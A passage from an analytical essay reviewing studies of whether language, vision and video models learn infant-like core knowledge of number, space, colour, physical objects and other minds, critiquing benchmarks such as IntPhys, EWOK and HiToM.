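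Other choices of method affect how human-like the line looks. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found systematic compression along the main direction of variation in the activations, but not along the direction that best predicts the number. They also tested random strings of letters, with longer strings standing in for larger numbers. In Pythia and Mistral, these lined up almost as neatly as the numbers did, so part of a model's apparent number line may reflect length. In GPT-2, the letters hardly lined up at all, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

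Models also have a number code unlike anything in infants. It works like a set of dials, one with ten positions, one with five and one with two. For the number 47, the dials read 7, 2 and 1. The ten-position dial also reads 7 for 57 and 907, even though the three numbers differ in size, so it is useless for estimating a quantity but good for finding the last digit of a sum. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that eight models from three families relied on the same dominant periods (the numbers of positions on the dials). Using this periodic structure, they could usually read a number's exact value from a model's activations with more than 90% accuracy, even in sentences about cooking or medicine.

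Some of this regularity is already in the text before a model learns anything. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and also in a count of how often each number occurs in a corpus. To find out what a network learns beyond these frequencies, they replaced every numeral in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The network's number representations still had these periods, but a simple classifier could no longer identify a number's last digit from them, as it usually could when the network was trained on the original text.

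The experiment distinguishes a representation that only reflects how people write numbers from one the network could calculate with. Text supplied both, but the network learned the usable one only when numerals appeared in meaningful contexts, next to the right words and the right other numbers. The logarithmic number line might also largely reflect how often numbers appear in text.

### A ratio effect without a sense of quantity

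A text corpus mixes counting, comparison and algebra, so it is hard to tell whether a model's sense of quantity, if it has one, came before its counting. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) instead trained a transformer with 300 million weights on artificial sequences, each generated by a different random system of equations. The model never saw a word or a meaningful numeral in training, and it had to work out the regularities of each sequence from its beginning.

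They then gave it a long prompt of worked comparisons between three-digit numerals, without changing its weights. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger numeral 97% of the time when one was twice the other, and 68% of the time when their ratio was 14 to 15. It also judged whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third, again more accurately when the ratio was easier. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich liken this to the number sense children have before they can calculate.

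The ratio effect could also come from how the model compares digits. When one three-digit number is twice another, their first digits always differ. When the ratio is 14 to 15, as with 700 and 750, the first digits are often the same and the answer depends on the second. A model that had learned the order of the first digits well and the rest poorly would show a ratio effect without representing quantities. The hidden variables that generated the model's training data were continuous, however, so it may also have learned something general about magnitudes. The result does show that a ratio effect on numerals requires neither natural language nor an inborn number system, so the effect is weak evidence of either.

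Pictures avoid the problem, because a group of dots has no digits. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) reports that the distance, size and ratio effects all emerge in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, as it trains. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested models that combine vision with language. Average accuracy fell to 52% as the number of objects rose from 20 to 100, and every model underestimated groups of more than about 50. The early layers that process the image contained information about number, and the better and worse models differed mainly in how much of it remained in the language layers. An approximate sense of number can therefore arise from training on images, with no special system for it. It is much less clear whether it can arise from training on text, since nearly all the evidence from text involves numerals.

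### Maps of named places

Text is full of place names, and a model can learn facts such as that Lyon is in France by repeating what it has read. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something more systematic in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran place names through Llama-2 models, which learned only from text, and tried to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations with a linear probe. A probe of this kind predicts a value as

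*w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a list of weights that the researcher fits to known examples, and *b* a constant. It recovered the approximate locations of places it had not been fitted to, at the scale of the world, the United States and New York City.

Testing a probe on new places is essential because it has so many weights that it can fit almost anything. Cacioli fitted 4,096 weights to 26 numbers, and the fit was perfect at every layer, so it gave no information about any layer. If a probe succeeds on new places, the activations are arranged consistently, with the same direction standing for north in Norway and in Chile.

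Writers seldom give coordinates, but they mention nearby places together more often than distant ones. Fu and colleagues describe work by Karkada and colleagues (2026), who found that word2vec, a much simpler program that learns from which words occur near each other, arranges locations in the same kind of geometry as language models do. They trace this to a symmetry in the text. How often two places appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are, not on where the pair lies on the map. Knowing roughly how far each town is from every other is enough to draw a map of them.

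The map is a discovery about what text contains, but a model may hardly use it. In Cacioli's experiments, lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres had the same logarithmic spacing as numbers, yet Llama and Mistral did no better than chance at picking the longer of two distances. The distances were in mixed units, and the activations for equal quantities in different units were far apart, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing lengths. A test with every distance in metres would settle this, but Cacioli did not run one.

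Finding a route is a stricter test of a map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn records of taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed a legal turn, but they performed badly when they had to take detours, and the street map reconstructed from their routes contained streets that do not exist. The models learned from symbols for turns and junctions rather than from prose, so the study does not show what a language model would do, but it does show that a system can give good directions without a coherent map. No one has yet shown that Llama-2 uses the map it has to give directions.

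Neither kind of map is much like the core system for places. A map of cities gives each named place a position that doesn't depend on the observer. An infant or a rat has to work out where it is and which way it is facing from the distances and directions of the surfaces around it. It needs no names to do this, and it could not use a list of coordinates without first working out where it was on the map.

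One could test a text-only model for the infant's system by describing a rectangular room where a toy lies in a corner with a long wall on its left and a short white wall on its right, then asking where someone should look for the toy after being spun around with their eyes closed. The opposite corner also has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, so only the colour of the short wall distinguishes the two. Toddlers of 18 months search both corners equally. A competent reader will use the white wall to pick the correct corner, and a good language model presumably will too. The right answer would show that the model can reason about a room and that it lacks the toddler's limitation.

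### Colour learned from words

People blind from birth show how much a human can learn about colour from language. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, an arbitrary fact of the kind that sighted people have little reason to mention. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had evidently learned how an object's colour depends on what kind of thing it is and what the colour is for.

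A large language model is trained on so much text that it learns most of the arbitrary facts as well. A model trained on about as much language as a child hears is a better comparison. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) trained small models on about ten million words. A model's representation of each word normally starts out random. For some of the models, Bylinina instead gave each word that labels things in pictures a starting representation based on how those things look, averaged from the representations of a network trained only on images. Bylinina then trained all the models only on text.

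The models then had to choose between sentences such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". The visual start raised accuracy by two to three percentage points in each of three repetitions, and the advantage lasted to the end of training. The gain was largest for colour, at 3.5 points, while tests of grammar showed no consistent benefit. Pictures therefore seem to supply some information about appearance that ten million words of text leave out, although the gain is small, and both kinds of model did little better than chance on the rarest words. Bylinina also could not show that the gain came from the words that had received a visual start, because those words were also the most frequent.

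The same unevenness appears in large models. In *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings agreed best on features that do not involve the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. They agreed less on sensory features, including touch, and least on movement features, such as how much one uses the hands. Models also trained on images were closer to people on the visual features.

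These results are consistent with what people tend to write about. Writers explain what colours mean and what they are used for, and mention typical colours often enough for a large model to learn them, but they say little about how velvet feels under a thumb. However, ratings are a verbal measure, so Trott's doubt about written tests applies to them. The gap Xu and colleagues found between models and people is informative because it appeared even though the test used text, the medium the models were trained on. Matches between models and people are harder to interpret.

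Sighted people may also get some of their visual knowledge from language. Lupyan and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on both images and language represented images much more as people do than networks trained on images alone. A perfect match between a text-trained model and a sighted adult would not show that the model has anything like vision, because language may have shaped both.

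### Separating a learned code from an early system

A model can recover the structure of number or space from text without having the system that infants start with. Infants' number system is approximate before they know any numerals, whereas a model's number code might be approximate only because people write small numbers more often than large ones. Both would produce the same logarithmic number line, so measuring that line more precisely will not distinguish them.

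Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, proposed measuring the variability around the line instead. The spread of people's and animals' estimates grows in proportion to the number, so if spread is modelled as growing with *n*<sup>α</sup>, their α is 1. In three language models, Cacioli measured how far a number's activations moved when the sentence around it changed. Along the direction that tracks size, α was about −0.2 in two models and −0.09 in the third, so the activations varied less for larger numbers. The variability closely followed how often each number occurs in text, presumably because common numbers appear in more varied contexts.

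The contrast with people is less strong than it looks, because the spread was measured on a logarithmic scale. Equal steps on this scale represent equal ratios, so a constant spread on it corresponds to a spread in ordinary numbers that grows in proportion to the number. Converting a value of −0.2 back to ordinary numbers gives a spread that grows roughly as *n*<sup>0.8</sup>, which is not far from the human pattern. Changing the sentence is also only a substitute for the random noise that makes a person misjudge a quantity.

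Changing how often each number appears would be a more decisive test. Krajcsi and colleagues did this with people, using new symbols, and Fu and colleagues have already trained models on text with altered numerals. Researchers could train one text-only model on ordinary text and another on text where passages about large numbers are much more common than passages about small ones, while keeping every sum and comparison true. If the second model spaced large numbers widely and crowded small ones together, frequency would explain its spacing. If both models kept the same logarithmic spacing and both confused 8 with 12 more than 8 with 16, frequency could not be the explanation. The models would also have to judge quantities shown without numerals, such as rows of repeated symbols, so that they could not get the answer from spelling or the order of the first digits.

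## Whether text alone teaches how objects and agents behave

People often write about numbers and place names, but they seldom need to mention that a ball still exists behind a screen. The behavior of objects and agents is therefore a harder test of what text can teach. Researchers have tested models trained only on text, models that also learn from images, and models trained on video without any language. Results from one kind of model may not apply to another. A model tested on pictures may fail because it processes the picture incorrectly, even if it has learned the relevant fact. A video model's success shows that video can teach that fact, but leaves open whether text can too.

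### A piano and a turn to the left

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024), a benchmark that appeared in the journal TACL the following year, pairs short contexts with sentences that fit one context and not the other. In one item, Ali is facing a piano and turns:

| Context | Sentence that fits |
|---|---|
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. | The piano is right of Ali. |
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right. | The piano is left of Ali. |

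The model does not have to answer a question. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the sentences, which should satisfy

P(piano right | turns left) > P(piano right | turns right)

P(piano left | turns right) > P(piano left | turns left)

Each line compares the same sentence after two contexts, so the result doesn't depend on which sentence is more common in ordinary text. Simple word association doesn't help, because a model that gives "left" a higher probability after "left" gets this item wrong.

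The benchmark tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters on 4,374 items in 11 domains. The best model scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people and 0.50 for guessing. The models' average score ranged from 0.86 for social interactions, such as helping and hindering, to 0.62 for spatial relations. The physical domains were also among the weakest. Anna Ivanova described the same unevenness at the 2025 symposium, and it fits the argument about what writers leave out.

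The items may also differ in how much computation they require. To place the piano, a model has to turn the scene around in a single pass, without writing anything down, but it may be able to judge a helpful act from what the words usually imply. The low spatial scores could therefore come partly from too little computation rather than too little information in the text. All 20 models predate reasoning models, which can write out the steps.

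Trott notes that models trained only to predict text are sensitive to whether an event is physically plausible and to what a character implicitly believes, though less so than people. This surprised him because he had expected such reasoning to require experience of the world. Later text-only models, including the one that Han and colleagues asked about a rubber band, have also learned a fair amount about physics. So models do learn about objects from text, but it is less clear how reliably they can apply what they learn to unfamiliar arrangements.

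### Adding pictures

Luo, Li and Deng, who argued that language models lack the foundations people have, also helped to run the largest test of that idea. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, gave 230 models 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities. For object permanence, a video might show someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and moving the cups around, and the model has to say where the ball is. These are some of the scores, in percent:

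| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence (hidden objects still exist) | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 | 59.1 |
| Perspective (what others see) | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 | 83.3 |
| Intentionality (what others want) | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 30.7 |
| Tool use | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 94.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models do worst on the abilities that children acquire first. However, they order the abilities by Jean Piaget's stages, which put understanding what others want in the last stage. Spelke's theory puts it among the earliest abilities, as part of core knowledge of agents. By her ordering, GPT-4o and o1 are good at one piece of core knowledge and bad at others, rather than lacking foundations in general.

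The models also differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model, is nearly twice as good as GPT-4o at judging what others see but far worse at judging what they want. Six of the eight reasoning models in the main comparison have this reversed pattern. A single missing foundation could hardly produce both patterns, so some of the differences probably come from how each model was trained or how it handles particular kinds of question.

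The evidence on model size is stronger. Li and colleagues found that increasing size improved performance significantly less on seven of the nine abilities they classify as early or intermediate than on the late ones. Larger models did worse on perspective-taking. Training models to reason made no significant difference to 10 of the 12 abilities. Putting a short description of the relevant concept before the question helped most, raising accuracy by more than 6%. A description of object permanence, for example, does not reveal which cup the ball is under, so some models apparently had knowledge that they were not using.

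To detect shortcuts, the researchers altered the pictures in 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct. One question is about the width of a bridge that looks narrower in the distance. In an ordinary photograph, the width is constant, and a model could answer correctly just because nearly all bridges are like that. A model that understands perspective should also notice when the width really changes. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures but scored below chance on the altered ones. Most models scored above chance on both, though well below people. These results, from only 45 pairs, support the claim that shortcuts inflate the scores, but not the stronger claim that larger models make no progress in understanding.

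### Failing to see or failing to know

Piaget's conservation tasks test whether someone recognizes that a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes, for instance when water is poured into a narrower glass. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, filmed 192 such events, involving number, length, volume and size, and 192 matching events in which the quantity did change. A model that always answers "the same" is right about only the first set.

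Many of the 112 models came close to doing that. Models that did better on the conserving videos tended to do worse on the others (correlation −0.51). Overall accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%; guessing among the three answers would give 33%. The six people who took a shortened version of the test got 98% right.

In a stricter analysis, a model had to get both videos of a pair right. Guessing would achieve this one time in nine, or 11%, but Luo and colleagues take 33% as chance here too and report that most models scored far below it. The 82 models that scored under 10% therefore did little worse than guessing. The three that passed 33% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did much better than guessing, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

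When the researchers also replaced the video frames with blank white images, 62 models still answered "the same" between 71% and 86% of the time, depending on what they had said about the real frames. With the real frames, they gave that answer for only about 60% of the videos in which the quantity stayed the same. The models evidently expect quantities to be conserved, presumably because of text, and the pictures disrupt that expectation without reliably helping them recognize when it is wrong. An examination of one small model suggests why. It gave more weight to the first frame and less to the later ones when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it noticed the change.

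Luo and colleagues gave 12 models written captions, with or without the video. If seeing were the only problem, the captions should have solved it, but accuracy did not become balanced. For number and length, the models still tended to say that nothing had changed, while for volume and size they now tended to say that something had. This counts against a purely visual explanation, but another language model wrote the captions and may have left out or misdescribed the crucial event. Captions written by people, such as "she pours in more water from a jug", would be a better test.

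Failing conservation tasks is also poor evidence that a model lacks core knowledge, because young children fail them too, even though they have had core knowledge since infancy. These models lack at least something that children take years to acquire.

A more recent test with sound points more clearly to perception as the problem. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, showed models clips that paired unfamiliar sounds with the movements of three cups, one of them hiding a ball. The models then heard a new series of sounds and had to choose the picture that showed where everything ended up. People got 84% right, but no model, including Gemini 4 Argon, did better than chance. Yet a model that receives the moves in writing can follow a ball under swapped cups by noting its position after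 each move. Gemini 4 Argon also struggled with the easier task of matching sounds to coloured lights, scoring 66%. The models seem to struggle mainly with turning sights and sounds into a list of moves, rather than with knowing that the ball stays under its cup.

### Measuring surprise in a network

Psychologists call the looking-time method they use with infants violation of expectation. It suits video models well, because a network that predicts video has expectations one can measure. The experimenter shows it two videos that are the same except that something impossible happens in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The network's surprise is its prediction error,

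surprise = |predicted representation − observed representation|

averaged over the video. The network passes if the impossible video surprises it more.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's V-JEPA in this way. V-JEPA learns by predicting an abstract representation of hidden parts of videos instead of their pixels, so it can ignore irrelevant detail. It was right on 98% of the pairs in a test called IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. A model that predicted pixels did little better than an untrained network.

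So did two multimodal language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL. But they had to watch both videos and say which one was impossible, whereas V-JEPA did not have to report anything. A language model, like a person, might have expectations that it does not report, so a fairer comparison would measure surprise in the language models' activations.

A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video, repeated many times, was still more than 70% accurate on every property that IntPhys tests. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can learn intuitive physics with a general method, without inborn core knowledge. V-JEPA was much less successful with interactions between objects. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that one object cannot pass through another.

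### The flaw in IntPhys

The 98% score probably overstates what V-JEPA had learned about how objects behave. Many of the impossible videos in IntPhys join the beginning of one computer animation to the end of another. Villar-Corrales and colleagues, who include Emmanuel Dupoux, one of the designers of IntPhys, found that the visual noise in the two animations differs by one or two shades of grey out of 255. The noise changes at the join, sometimes seconds before anything impossible is visible. They wrote a simple program that detects only this change, and it scored 99.8%.

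They then removed the difference in noise and tested several models again. The table gives the percentage correct, and guessing gives about 50:

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys, repaired | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that detects the noise | 99.8 | – | – |
| V-JEPA 2 (size H) | 87.3 | 69.4 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (size G) | 92.4 | 64.6 | 47.2 |
| AVJ-WM, also trained on sound | 99.4 | 70.8 | 49.0 |
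| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 77.4 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 |

They did not retest the V-JEPA model that had scored 98%, but the drops in the newer models' scores give reason to doubt that figure. The flaw does not affect GRASP or InfLevel, so the more modest results on those tests still hold. The newer models also remained clearly above chance on the repaired videos. AVJ-WM scored 82% on continuity, the principle that objects move along unbroken paths, and 66% on permanence. Video prediction therefore teaches a network something about objects, but much less than the original result suggested.

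Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) had already designed a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with more complex scenes. It covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, meaning that objects' properties do not change without a reason. The video models do no better than guessing on this test.

One possible reason is that they learn from the wrong videos. Infants watch the world from their own position, while most videos on the internet are edited clips and tutorials. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three other video models, one of them trained on more than a million hours, scored 52% to 54%.

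Su and colleagues infer that changing the amount and type of visual data may not be enough, and that a learner may also need to act. This is possible, but every model they tested scored close to chance, so the benchmark was too hard to show whether a child's view is better or worse training data than the internet's. A child also sees far more than 472 hours in two and a half years. The models do differ on the repaired version of the original IntPhys, so it would be a more sensitive test.

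In early 2025, one could cite V-JEPA as evidence that video teaches what language models lack. By late 2026, the leading multimodal language models were well ahead on the harder test, IntPhys 2, even though they had to judge each video without seeing its partner. GPT-6 Astra scored 77% and Gemini 4 Argon 75%, still about 20 points below people. These models had learned from images as well as text, so their scores do not show that text taught them about objects. But training largely on language has evidently not prevented them from learning to recognise many impossible events.

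A model can judge a pair of videos correctly even when the impossible event did not cause its surprise. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and measured prediction error only there. This local measure changed the verdict on 43 of 150 pairs for a partly trained model that had learned from children's head cameras. Of the 66 pairs that the model got right by the usual measure, 19 were wrong by the local one, so the extra surprise came from elsewhere in the video. Su and colleagues' model fell from about 80% to 54% on continuity. A larger V-JEPA model rose from about 68% to 73%, so some of the successes remain under the local measure.

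### What people want and what they believe

The best-known test of reasoning about agents is the false-belief test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? Answering correctly requires keeping Sally's belief separate from the facts. Psychologists have written about this story for decades, so a language model may have learned the answer along with the story.

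Altered versions of a test help show whether a model has only memorised the usual answer. In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent GPT models solved false-belief problems, including one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Someone who has only read the label should expect chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied with a version in which the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed there was chocolate inside, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end. Kosinski later added control stories in which the person knows the truth, and counted a problem as solved only if a model got all eight versions right. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-4's result is hard to attribute to a memorised ending, because the same ending would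 be wrong in the controls.

Models still have trouble with beliefs about beliefs. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three tests. The hardest, HiToM, includes characters who deceive one another and asks questions up to the fourth order, such as "Where does Ann think Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the marble is?" OpenAI's o3 got 83.8% right at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. On the two easier tests, effort made almost no difference.

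Gong and colleagues take this to mean that long reasoning, which helps in mathematics, can harm reasoning about other minds. But they limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. Many of these responses may have been cut off before the model reached an answer. This would also explain why a small Qwen model improved from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

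Other results suggest that the limit is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the Qwen models did much better on HiToM without the multiple-choice options, and their reasoning showed that they had been comparing the options instead of working out the answer. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step, which led it to write a moderate amount, raised its score from 66.5% to 72.3%. Testing whether long reasoning itself hurts would require repeating the experiment with a much higher limit.

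False-belief tests are also a poor guide to core knowledge of agents. Children usually do not pass the spoken version until about age four, and fourth-order beliefs are difficult even for adults. Three-month-olds expect a hand to go straight to its goal, which is simpler because it does not require knowing what anyone believes. A model could fail HiToM and still have this expectation, or pass the story about Sally without it.

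EWoK's method for the piano would also work for goals. In both contexts, a woman climbs over a wall to reach a well. In the first, the wall is still there the next morning, and in the second, someone has taken it down overnight. A model that attributes goals as infants do should assign a lower probability to "she climbs" in the second context and a higher probability to "she walks straight across." Experimenters could use unfamiliar obstacles and goals instead of the wall and the well, so that the model could not rely on a story it had read. A text-only model that passed would have learned from text an expectation that infants have before they can speak.
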